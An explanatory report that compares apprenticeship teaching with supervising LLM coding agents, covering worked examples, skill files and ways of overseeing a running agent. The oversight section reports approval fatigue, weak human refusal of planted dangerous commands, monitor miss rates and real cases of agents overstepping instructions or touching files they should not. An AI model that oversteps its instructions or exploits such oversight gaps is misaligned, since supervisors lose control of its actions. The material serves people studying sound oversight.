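# Supervising LLM agents like apprentices: showing examples, monitoring work and correcting errors at the right moment

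## How apprentices are taught and how an LLM agent works

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that reads text and produces more text. In an LLM agent, the model works on a task by choosing an action, such as opening a file or running a command. It then reads the result and chooses the next action, until it judges the task finished. The supervisor is the person, or sometimes a second model, that directs the agent, watches its work and corrects it.

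Much of what a supervisor does resembles a master craftsman's work with an apprentice: demonstrating the work, watching, stepping in, explaining, and handing over more over time. Some developers have based designs on this resemblance. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose that an agent start by only observing and earn its independence skill by skill, with a person authorising every promotion. Their trial used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with another language model grading the output, and they present it as an illustration of the mechanism. Others have reversed the roles. In *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors* (2026), the model is the mentor and a human designer is the learner.

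The analogy between apprentices and LLM agents needs testing, because advice that works for a sixteen-year-old in a workshop may be useless or harmful when applied to software. The relevant evidence comes from studies of how people learn a skill and experiments on how agents respond to examples and corrections. The experiments are recent, and many used models older or smaller than the leading ones of December 2026.

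### The master and the apprentice

The best-known analysis of apprenticeship is *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (Collins, Brown and Newman, 1986), a technical report that became a book chapter in 1989. It relies heavily on the anthropologist Jean Lave's description of a tailoring shop in West Africa.

An apprentice in that shop spends a long time watching tailors make clothes. The master's part in this is *modelling*, performing the task where the learner can see it. The apprentice then tries the task while the master watches and offers guidance, which is *coaching*. Coaching includes *scaffolding*, the reminders and practical help that let a beginner complete a whole job he could not manage alone. Once the apprentice has grasped the task, the master helps less and less, which is *fading*.

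The order of the work matters too. Apprentices start with scissors, needle and scraps, then sew together pieces that someone else has cut, and later learn to draw and cut the pieces themselves. Their first garments are drawers, which have straight seams, few parts and no pockets. They move on to blouses, which have curved lines and collars. Because they assemble before they cut, they know how a garment fits together before they have to produce any part of it. Lave's hypothesis, which Collins and his co-authors adopt, is that watching also gives learners a picture of the whole, which helps them make sense of later corrections.

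Tailoring has one great convenience as a subject. Master and apprentice can both see the work, and a badly set collar looks wrong. Nobody can see a pupil reading, or a mathematician deciding to give up on an approach. To teach skills of that kind, the three researchers proposed *cognitive apprenticeship*, which keeps the workshop methods and adds three more. Collins, Brown and Holum (1991), in *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a version for schoolteachers, set out all six:

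- *Modelling* now requires the expert to think aloud. Alan Schoenfeld, who taught problem-solving to college students, invited his class to bring him hard problems and tried to solve them on the spot, sometimes floundering.
- *Coaching* means observing learners at work and giving hints, feedback and new tasks.
- *Scaffolding* is support fitted to what the learner cannot yet do, and it includes fading.
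- *Articulation* is any way of getting learners to put their reasoning into words. Schoenfeld would ask a group what they were doing, why, and how success in it would help them find a solution. In time the students came to ask themselves.
- *Reflection* has learners compare their own way of working with an expert's, often by replaying the decisive moments of both.
- *Exploration* leaves learners to frame problems for themselves within a general goal.

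Reciprocal teaching, a method of Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown, is one of the showcase examples of this approach with people. Teacher and pupils take turns leading a discussion of a paragraph. Collins and colleagues report that in a pilot with poor readers, comprehension scores rose from 15 to 85 percent after about twenty sessions. Six months later scores were at 60 percent, and one more session brought them back to 85. These effects are very large, but Collins and colleagues chose the method as a success story. It also combines modelling, coaching, scaffolding and fading, so we can't tell from the result which of them produced the gains.

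Cognitive apprenticeship is well known, but later evidence for it is limited. *A Review of Cognitive Apprenticeship Methods in Computing Education Research* (Shah and Soosai Raj, 2024) found 143 papers that mention it, of which only 17 tested a teaching approach based on it. Those 17 reported benefits such as higher pass rates and more enthusiastic students. One reported a 48% gain on a final test compared with teaching that involved little or no coaching. Only three of the 17 covered all six methods, and most concentrated on modelling, scaffolding and coaching, so the support for articulation, reflection and exploration is weaker. Collins, Brown and Newman themselves called apprenticeship "a suggestive rather than an exact model" for schools, and classroom teaching is much closer to a tailor's apprenticeship than supervising a language model is.

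### The agent's loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the inside of Codex, the coding agent of his employer, OpenAI. Around the model sits an ordinary program, the *harness*, which does everything except the thinking. It goes through these steps:

1. The harness assembles a text containing general instructions, a list of the tools on offer, a note of the folder the agent is working in, and the user's request.
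2. The model reads the text and produces either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to display a file.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the harness runs it and adds both the request and the result to the end of the text.
4. The harness submits the whole enlarged text to the model, which goes back to step 2.

One action together with its result makes a *step*, and the ordered record of steps on a task is the *trajectory*. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, give the loop a compact notation. Let g be the goal, o₀ what the agent can observe at the start, and rᵢ, aᵢ and oᵢ the reasoning it records, the action it takes and the result it gets at step i. After t steps the trajectory is

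τₜ = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

and the agent draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the goal and the trajectory:

aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | g, τₜ)

The symbol π stands for the agent's policy, its general way of choosing an action in a given situation. The model behind π normally stays the same during a task, so a supervisor who wants a different next action has to change what is to the right of the bar, by rewording the goal or adding something to the record.

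An agent can correct some of its errors by seeing the results of its actions. In a trajectory that Duan and colleagues reproduce, an agent searching for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there at step 4. Without any outside help, it recognised the mistake at step 5, and by step 8 it had reopened the airline's site and resumed the search.

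A user's comment reaches the model the same way a tool's result does. The user in Bolin's example asks for an architecture diagram, gets one, and complains that it is missing the bike shed. Codex adds the complaint to the end of the text, and the model reads it along with everything that came before. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a user can also type a correction while the agent is working. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the model reads the correction as soon as the running tool calls finish, before its next step.

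### Where teaching can go

The *context* is the text that the model can read at a given moment: instructions, examples, its own earlier steps and any corrections. The *weights* are the numbers inside the model that its developer adjusted during training, and they do not change in ordinary use. People have nothing quite like this division. Correcting an apprentice's stitching changes the apprentice at least a little, but correcting an agent changes only its context.

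Teaching an agent through its current context takes one sentence of typing and can affect its next action, but this kind of teaching is also the most easily lost. A new session in Claude Code starts without the earlier conversation. Within a session, the context has a maximum size, and the harness replaces it with a summary when it fills up. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may then be lost.

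Stored notes last longer because they are kept in files outside the model, which the harness loads into the context of later sessions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two types in Claude Code: instructions that the user writes, and notes that the agent makes for itself from corrections and discoveries. For the instructions, Anthropic advises users to write down "what you'd otherwise re-explain". Both types affect the model only as text in its context, so it may read a note and still not follow it.

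Further training changes the model's weights, but it needs many examples, computing power and access to the model, and most supervisors lack at least one of these. Most agents in use are therefore what *Memento-Skills* (2026) calls "frozen" and can adapt only through their input. Weber and Taneja propose storing each correction for immediate use, then training the model on the collected corrections once there are enough.

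The CLE Team (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, put the two lasting destinations into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is whatever the harness stores outside them, e is new experience, including any feedback, and U is the procedure that turns experience into changes to θ or s. In a frozen model, only s can change. The team tested 17 combinations of frozen model and harness on professional assignments that build on one another. Telling an agent what was wrong with a failed submission and letting it try once more raised the share of assignments completed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from the second attempt rather than the feedback.

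The table below compares how apprentices are taught with how an LLM agent works. A *worked example*, in the first row, is a task with a complete step-by-step solution, which the learner sees before attempting a similar task.

| Method | Master or teacher | Supervisor of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Does the task where the learner can watch | Puts a worked example into the context |
| Coaching | Watches the learner work and gives hints | Reads the trajectory as it grows and adds corrections |
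| Scaffolding | Does the parts the learner cannot yet do | Supplies a plan, some tests or a half-finished file |
| Fading | Helps less as the learner improves | Checks fewer steps and lets the agent do more without asking |
| Articulation | Asks the learner to explain | Asks the agent to write out its plan and reasons |
| Reflection | Has the learner compare his work with an expert's | Gives the agent an expert's solution to compare with its own |
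| Exploration | Sets a broad goal | States a goal and leaves the choice of tasks to the agent |

The analogy fits some rows better than others. Modelling and coaching are easy because they only involve adding text. Fading is a more doubtful fit. A master supervises less because the apprentice has learned. If an agent's weights have not changed, a supervisor who does the same must be trusting the stored notes or have found that the agent could already do the job.

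### The expense-report case

This report uses an invented case to try out the methods. A firm tracks staff expenses in a small web program. Employees enter their expenses, managers approve them, and the accounts office works from a list of the reports, which it can filter by employee or department. The supervisor is a programmer who has maintained the program for years. She gives a coding agent a one-line instruction: "Add a date filter to the expense-report list."

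Five files are relevant to the task. `report_list.html` lays out the page, `filters.py` contains the two existing filters, and `reports.py` fetches reports from the database. `dates.py` converts dates between formats, and `test_reports.py` contains automatic tests. The agent will need about 40 steps, perhaps a dozen for reading, fifteen for editing, and the rest for running the tests and fixing any problems they reveal.

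Forty actions is realistic for a modest job. Coding agents in *SWE-Trail* (2026) averaged between 39 and 41 actions per task. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the median was 39 to 42 turns for a small model and 70 to 74 for a much larger one from the same family. Harder work takes longer. On one difficult set of programming tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the median was 150 steps before extra training and 98 after it. Sessions in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), where users add requirements as the work proceeds, averaged about seven user messages, which gives a rough idea of how often a supervisor might speak.

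The supervisor's instruction leaves out several things she knows, one of which the agent can discover by reading. Reports from before 2021 came from an older system that put the day before the month, and `dates.py` already has a function that handles them. Unless the agent opens that file, it will probably write its own function and get the old reports wrong.

Other facts are not in any of the five files. The firm's payroll program, which lives on another machine, calls a function in `reports.py` every Friday and will break if the function's output changes structure. Every report also carries two dates, the day on the receipt and the day the employee submitted the claim. The accounts office uses "date" to mean the date on the receipt, because it has to put each cost in the right month. Everyone in the building knows this, so the supervisor did not think to mention it. Weber and Taneja concede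 that, more generally, experts cannot fully explain what they know, and that any finite set of observations fits many different accounts of how they work.

The tests would pass even if the agent filtered on the submission date, because every sample report in `test_reports.py` has the same day in both fields.

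## Choosing and writing worked examples

An example can show an agent how people at a firm do a job, including habits nobody has written down. In the expense-report case, the list already has two filters, so the supervisor can quickly paste the code for one into the context. Doing so might help the agent, make no difference, or make its work worse. Research on human learners suggests why all three can happen.

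### What examples do for people

In the 1970s, teachers usually taught problem-solving by setting a lot of problems. John Sweller and Graham Cooper tested an alternative in 1985, in five experiments on algebra. Some students studied worked examples paired with practice problems, while others spent the same time on practice alone. According to Andy Matuschak's published reading notes, students who had studied examples later solved similar problems in about half the time and made a fifth as many errors. The advantage disappeared on problems that differed even modestly from the ones they had studied.

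Later research supports this *worked-example effect*. Christina Areizaga Barbieri and her colleagues combined 55 experiments in mathematics and found a moderate benefit over standard methods such as solving practice problems. Students given examples scored about half a standard deviation higher on average (g = 0.48, according to the education blog Learning and the Brain), though results varied across the experiments.

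*Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) reviews the early experiments, in which students who only practised tended to use trial and error, while those given examples paid more attention to how a problem was built. The paper links this to *schemas*, the memory structures that let an expert recognise a type of problem and recall the method for it. Poor layout can cancel the benefit. When Tarmizi and Sweller gave students geometry examples that separated the diagram from the proof, the examples were no better than practice. Moving the explanations into the diagram made the examples effective.

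Learners also get very different amounts out of the same example. *The Content of Self-Explanations* describes how Michelene Chi and colleagues had college students read four chapters of a physics textbook, study the examples and then solve problems. The students talked aloud throughout. *Self-explanations* (1989), by Chi's group, reports that the good students kept adding their own explanations, especially about the conditions under which a step applies. The study had only eight students, as Matuschak notes. It also compared good students with poor ones, so it cannot show that explaining caused the better results.

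Renkl, Atkinson and Maier, in *From Example Study to Problem Solving*, proposed moving learners gradually from studying examples to working alone. The learner starts with a complete example, fills in more and more missing steps in later ones, and finishes with a whole problem. Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill (2003), in *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, describe this as reliably better than alternating examples and problems, at least for test questions similar to the practised ones. Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010), in *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, ran a laboratory and a classroom experiment with a computer tutor. Students learned more when the tutor removed steps according to each student's understanding than when it followed a fixed schedule.

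Renkl and Atkinson conclude in *Structuring the Transition From Example Study to Problem Solving* that learners benefit more from studying examples early in learning a skill and from solving problems later. In 2003, Slava Kalyuga and colleagues described a more general pattern, the *expertise reversal effect*, in which guidance that helps beginners can hinder skilled learners. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a summary of their paper, attributes this to the limits of working memory. A skilled learner already knows how to approach the problem but still has to read the guidance and fit it to what she knows, which takes attention away from the problem. In *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, Kalyuga (2007) notes that the findings fit research from the 1960s onwards on how the best teaching method varies with the student.

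### How an example changes a model's output

*In-context learning* means that a model picks up a task from examples in its context, with no change to its weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard terms *few-shot* for a context that contains a few examples and *zero-shot* for one that contains only instructions. OpenAI's GPT-3 made few-shot learning famous in 2020 by performing many tasks when given a handful of example inputs and outputs.

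One hypothesis is that the model infers from the examples which task the user wants. Let x be the new input, y the output, D the examples, and k any task that the model is able to perform. Then

p(y | x, D) = Σₖ p(y | x, k) · p(k | x, D)

The examples affect only the last factor, the probability of each task. Suppose a model has to write out the date 03/04/2019, which could mean 3 April or March 4. The model can already read dates both ways, but an example in the context that turns 25/12/2019 into 25 December makes the day-first reading much more probable.

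If this is right, examples should help a model choose among its abilities but give it few new ones. Results from the 5-billion-parameter model in *LittleLearner* (2026) fit this prediction. The model was trained only on material limited to primary-school level. Hand-written solutions in its context made its answers shorter and more like the examples. They modestly improved its results on primary-school mathematics, but not on harder mathematics. In a related 2022 study, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in classification examples with random ones. Accuracy fell surprisingly little, so the models were learning mostly about the format and the range of possible answers.

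An example still has to resemble the task in relevant ways, such as complexity. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) gave models eight solved logic problems before a new one. On the more complicated problems, the examples improved results when they were equally complicated, but simple examples brought no significant improvement.

Early few-shot prompts were short because models could read only a few thousand *tokens*, or word fragments, at a time. By 2024, researchers could fit hundreds or thousands of examples in a prompt, and this *many-shot* learning further improved results on a range of tasks. It is less practical when each example is a 40-step job, so a supervisor has to choose a few.

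### Worked solutions and reasoning models

Worked solutions can reduce the accuracy of *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek was worried about this and evaluated its reasoning model R1 without examples. It adds that OpenAI's guidance for its own reasoning models recommends against prompts that spell out steps of reasoning.

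Most of the examples had been written by people for weaker models and may not have been good enough, so Wang and colleagues used a collection of 114,000 problems with high-quality reasoning. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems and put one or more of them into the context. All five models they tested, the largest with 32 billion parameters, did worse than with no examples. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points and three lowered it by 4 to 8.

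Wang and colleagues' case studies suggest that the models copied too much from the examples. One question was about choosing chairs in a row so that no chosen chair has a chosen chair on both sides. The accompanying example listed forbidden pairs of neighbours, and the model wrongly decided that no two neighbouring chairs could be chosen, although only three in a row are forbidden. Another case is weaker evidence because the step they treat as wrongly copied is correct. The question was about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model said that the digits in odd and even positions each add up to 18, which is true because the digits total 36 and no other split makes the number divisible by 11.

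As in expertise reversal, help meant for weak learners harmed strong ones, but the cause seems to be different. Skilled people do worse because they have to reconcile an example with a method they already know, whereas the models mistook one problem for another. Atkinson and colleagues describe being misled by surface features in this way as typical of novices. Wang and colleagues also did not show that the same examples helped weaker models, which a reversal would require.

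The examples helped when the model first listed how the example and the new question were similar and different, then worked out which parts of the method still applied, and finally solved the question without the example's solution in view. GPT-4.1 scored 48% on AIME this way, compared with 34% with no example. AIME has 30 problems, so this is about four more correct answers. The reasoning model o1-mini gained only 2.7 points.

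### Recorded trajectories

Unlike a model answering exam questions, an agent needs to know which tools are available, what those tools return and what the finished job should look like. It cannot work out these facts by reasoning alone, but it can learn them from a recording of an earlier job.

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, tested recordings on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps for tasks such as email, payments and shopping. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that does not reason at length before answering. It attempted 168 tasks, grouped into sets of three variants.

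| Examples in the context | Tasks solved | Groups with all three variants solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One written by hand, the same for every task | 50.6% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| One recording, chosen at random | 58.9% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| One recording of the most similar task | 64.0% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| The two most similar recordings | 63.7% | 44.6% | 12.6 |
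| Two recordings chosen as a pair | 65.8% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

Even a randomly chosen recording of an agent's own work helped more than the hand-written example, which was a simplified version of a job. A recording of a similar task helped more than a random one. The benefit of adding a second recording depended on how the researchers measured similarity. With the measure used for the single and two most similar recordings in the table, the second recording saved steps but did not help the agent solve more tasks. With another measure, it raised the share of tasks solved from 61.0% to 64.9%. The agent did best when the two recordings were chosen together to cover as much of the new task as possible. Compared with the best single recording, this pair made the agent more consistent across variants but helped it solve few additional tasks. Using two recordings instead of one raised the cost per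 task by 40%.

Showing short extracts when the agent needs them uses fewer resources. After each step, the harness searches the recordings for a thought similar to the agent's latest one. It shows the agent the matching step and the one after it, then removes them once the agent has chosen its next action. The extracts generally improved results and used almost no extra resources, but they made no difference to an agent that already had two well-chosen recordings.

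Agents can also build up their own examples. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, had an agent save every successful trajectory and retrieve relevant parts of them during later tasks. Its success rate rose from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and from 75% to 79% on database queries. Some of the saved trajectories had succeeded despite bad decisions, however, and an agent that imitated them repeated those decisions. The researchers therefore gave each trajectory τ a score:

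Q(τ) = Σᵢ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σᵢ fᵢ(τ)

Here oᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded at task i and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ(τ) is the number of times it retrieved τ during that task. If the agent retrieved a trajectory four times in a task it succeeded at and six times in a task it failed, the trajectory's score is 0.4. With better selection of trajectories, the agent's success rate on ALFWorld reached 93%.

A supervisor who wants to reuse a finished job as an example should check it for lucky guesses and wasted steps. But if every example is cleaned up this way, the agent gets no guidance on recovering from its own errors. The supervisor can also save a general routine instead of the recording. Agent Workflow Memory, a 2024 method, has a model extract the steps that several trajectories share and replace specific names and values with placeholders.

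### Skill files

A *skill* is a folder of reusable guidance for a type of task. It contains a file of instructions and may also contain scripts, templates or worked examples. The agent reads a short description of the skill and opens it if it is relevant.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, most of which would take a specialist at least an hour. Each combination attempted every task three times with expert-written skills and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 43.0% to 61.2% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 from 46.8% to 66.5% in Codex. Reasoning models clearly still benefit from being shown how to do a job, even if worked solutions to exam questions confuse them.

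A supervisor will probably see a smaller gain on her own tasks, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. Even so, *Skill-Venus* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, describes the gap in SkillsBench as relatively small. The tasks have also changed between versions, so *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) says that scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

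These figures allow a rough test of expertise reversal. If stronger models needed guidance less, models with higher pass rates without skills should gain less from them. Across the 18 combinations, the correlation between that pass rate and the gain is practically zero (about −0.03), and the weakest model gained the least. The subject of the task mattered more. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, and Li and colleagues suggest that models gain less where their training already covers the subject well. A coding agent is therefore more likely to need help with a firm's particular practices than with programming.

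Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. When the researchers read the trajectories, they found agents following a needlessly elaborate procedure or using software they could not debug. Some agents gave up a good approach of their own for a generic recipe, which is the closest parallel here to expertise reversal in people. The drops were small, at most 7.4 points (four attempts out of 54), so chance may explain some of them.

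Shorter skills appeared to work better. Agents gained 19.0 points on tasks with compact instructions and 21.5 on those with standard-length instructions, compared with 14.5 for detailed instructions and 0.7 for the longest. Li and colleagues therefore recommend focused guidance, but they compared different tasks, not long and short versions of the same skill, and only five tasks had the longest instructions. Their reading of the ten most successful cases is more useful for writing skills. Those skills contained details an agent could hardly guess, such as a script with sensible settings, a quirk in the data or the exact output format.

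When agents wrote skills for themselves, their pass rate was 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills in the three combinations that Li and colleagues tested. Bad advice was only part of the problem, because in 10 of the 12 trajectories they examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. Timing may matter too, since these agents wrote their instructions before attempting the task, whereas the agent in Sarukkai and colleagues' experiments saved only work that had succeeded. It seems safer to have an agent write up a job after finishing it, and to check the result.

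### How to stop an agent copying the wrong thing

Both people and models tend to copy features of an example that have nothing to do with why it worked, so it helps to vary the examples. Atkinson and colleagues describe a study by Reed and Bolstad in which college students learned to solve problems about people working at different speeds. Students who saw one simple and one complex example did best on the test, better even than students who had one example and a written procedure.

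The examples should also differ on the surface. Quilici and Mayer taught students to choose between statistical tests. Some students saw similar stories in all the problems that needed a particular test. Others saw several different stories for each test, and the same stories were used for every test. The second group was better at choosing the right test, because the stories in their examples were unrelated to which test was needed.

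Another remedy is to include a *near miss*, a case that looks like the others but needs different treatment. The closest evidence comes from research on examples that contain mistakes. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) combines 42 papers and finds a small average benefit (g = 0.136). The benefit was larger when the material explained the mistake or asked learners to explain it. A supervisor who includes a near miss should therefore explain why it needs different treatment.

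The supervisor can also mark the *decision point*, where the right method depends on a feature of the case. Catrambone and Holyoak used four examples to teach students about a probability distribution, and added notes for half of the students on the purpose of each group of steps. The notes helped with only one of the four unfamiliar test problems, but Catrambone's later studies found more consistent benefits. Even a meaningless label for a group of steps helped, probably because it made students ask why the steps belonged together.

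Relying on an agent to ask that question is risky, so the supervisor should write out the condition. The good students in Chi's study worked out such conditions for themselves, and Wang and colleagues used a comparison step to make models look for them. Li and colleagues likewise advise people who write skills to state when a procedure applies and to offer a simpler alternative.

### Two examples for the date filter

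The obvious example for the expense-report job is the code that added the department filter, about 60 lines with no comments. The agent would read most of this code anyway, so pasting it in adds little information, but it does suggest that the new filter should work the same way. The department filter compares the value stored in the database directly with the user's choice. A strong agent would probably realise that a date filter needs a start and an end instead of a list of departments, but it might still copy the direct comparison. The filter would then read 03/04/2019 in an old report as 4 March instead of 3 April. A test modelled on the department filter's test would miss this error if its sample reports were all recent.

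A better example is shorter and built around the decision:

> Before adding a filter, we check whether we can compare the stored value as it is. We can for the department filter, because every report spells the department names the same way. For the start-date search on the staff page, we first convert records from before 2021 with `dates.py`, because they put the day first. The reminder emails shouldn't be copied as an example, because they compare dates directly, which works only because they never deal with reports more than a month old.

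The department filter and the staff search look different but depend on the same question. The reminder emails are the near miss. Their code most resembles what the agent needs, so the agent might well have copied it. With this note, the agent would probably check how far back the expense reports go, find some from before 2021 and use `dates.py`.

For a single job, the supervisor could get the same result by writing "Use `dates.py` for reports from before 2021." If she expects to ask for more filters, the longer note is worth writing, and she should save it as a skill.

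The note covers only the problem she thought of. It leaves out that the payroll program depends on `reports.py` and that the accounts office goes by the date on the receipt. She wrote it from the code, where neither fact appears. An agent that followed her note exactly could still filter by the wrong date, even if it converted every date correctly.

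## Deciding what to watch and how closely

An agent's work is harder to take in at a glance than a tailor's, because a 40-step job leaves a long record of commands, file contents and edits. The supervisor has to choose which parts to look at, and when. She has four main options, which she can combine:

- *Approving the plan.* The agent reads the relevant files and writes out what it intends to do, then waits for her agreement before changing anything.
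- *Approving each action.* The harness asks her permission before every edit or command.
- *Watching the agent run.* The agent works without asking. She follows the trajectory and interrupts if something looks wrong.
- *Checking the result.* She leaves the agent alone until it has finished, then looks at what it produced.

Below is a rough comparison of the options for the date filter. The figure of 28 requests assumes that the harness requires approval for edits and commands but lets the agent read files freely.

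| Option | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Cost to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | A misunderstanding, before any code exists | Anything the plan leaves out, and later departures from it | A page of reading |
| Approving each action | A harmful command, before it runs | An error spread over several harmless-looking edits | About 28 requests |
| Watching the agent run | A wrong direction, while little work depends on it | Small errors in a long record | Her attention for the whole job |
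| Checking the result | Failures that anyone can see | Defects that pass the tests, and actions that leave no trace in the code | Reading the finished code, and perhaps having it redone |

All of this assumes that the supervisor pays attention, and much of the evidence is about how often people do.

### Approving each action

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a side effect called *approval fatigue*, in which people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop looking closely at the requests. It reports that users accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, since most requests are for safe, routine commands.

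A better test is whether people refuse a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check by a second model that reviews the agent's actions blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can explain the fall, but not the low rate at the start. Some testers may never have read the requests, and some may have cared less because the code was not their own.

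Anthropic published this result while making the automatic check the default for most of its plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) responds to the announcement. He accepts that approval fatigue is real but points out that 11% of the harmful commands would still get through, and he wants independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, the check missed 17%. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

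In a short session, though, approving each action may stop more overreach than writing rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Among the first 94 participants, those who approved actions as they came up blocked 25 percentage points more overreach than those who had written four rules in advance. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result still counts against replacing all approval with rules.

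Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Awareness of the risks did not help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions this way, compared with 43% of the rest.

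These are self-reports, and approving a familiar command unread can be sensible. Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show the lines an agent has added or removed, were less likely to approve actions unread for four of the seven types, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Constant approval requests can also lead users to switch off the protection. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A supervisor who has repeatedly clicked "approve" should therefore be wary of an offer to stop asking.

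Reserving approval for a few actions that are hard to undo makes more sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports signs that oversight of every action is under strain, and lists flagging irreversible actions as one alternative. For the date filter, that might mean two or three approval requests instead of 28.

### Approving the plan

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to act.

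*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026), a public collection of sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs, shows the same pattern. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions. A *turn* is everything the agent does between one user message and the next. In 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, the agent's last action was to submit a finished plan, although such submissions made up only 0.1% of all agent actions. Many users evidently read the plan and stopped the agent before it started on the code.

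A plan is short and covers the decisions that users most want to make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A request to run a particular command is usually about how to do the work.

However, rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean the user has found a mistake in it. She may prefer another approach, or may have changed her mind after seeing the first one. Anthropic reports a test with dangerous commands but none with deliberately flawed plans. The evidence shows that people engage with plans, which is a good reason to use them, but not how many bad plans they catch.

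Careful reading of a plan won't catch some misunderstandings. "Filter the reports by date" would look right to a supervisor who takes "date" to mean the day on the receipt, but the agent could faithfully carry out that step using the day of submission. She would catch this only if the plan named the database field. A plan with that level of detail is worth requesting wherever a word has two possible meanings.

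She can't count on the agent to raise the question. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues examined, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that on complex tasks, Claude asked questions more often than people interrupted it. The two studies cover different users and periods. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

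### Watching a running agent

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%.

Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the company mentions other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving every action. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

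Even so, most correction happens after the agent has stopped. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but pushed back after 45.7% of them by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. (These figures differ from those in the first release, which had less than a third as many sessions.) The 45.7% figure is approximate because a language model decided which messages counted as pushback, and it agreed with human judges on 79 of 100 test messages. One likely reason for the gap is that the median turn lasted only about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to read the agent's work and object. One turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, which is long enough for a supervisor to watch the work if she can stay attentive.

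When developers do step in, it is usually because the agent is going the wrong way. Wu and colleagues asked for their reasons and allowed more than one:

| Reason for stepping in | Developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had asked for | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
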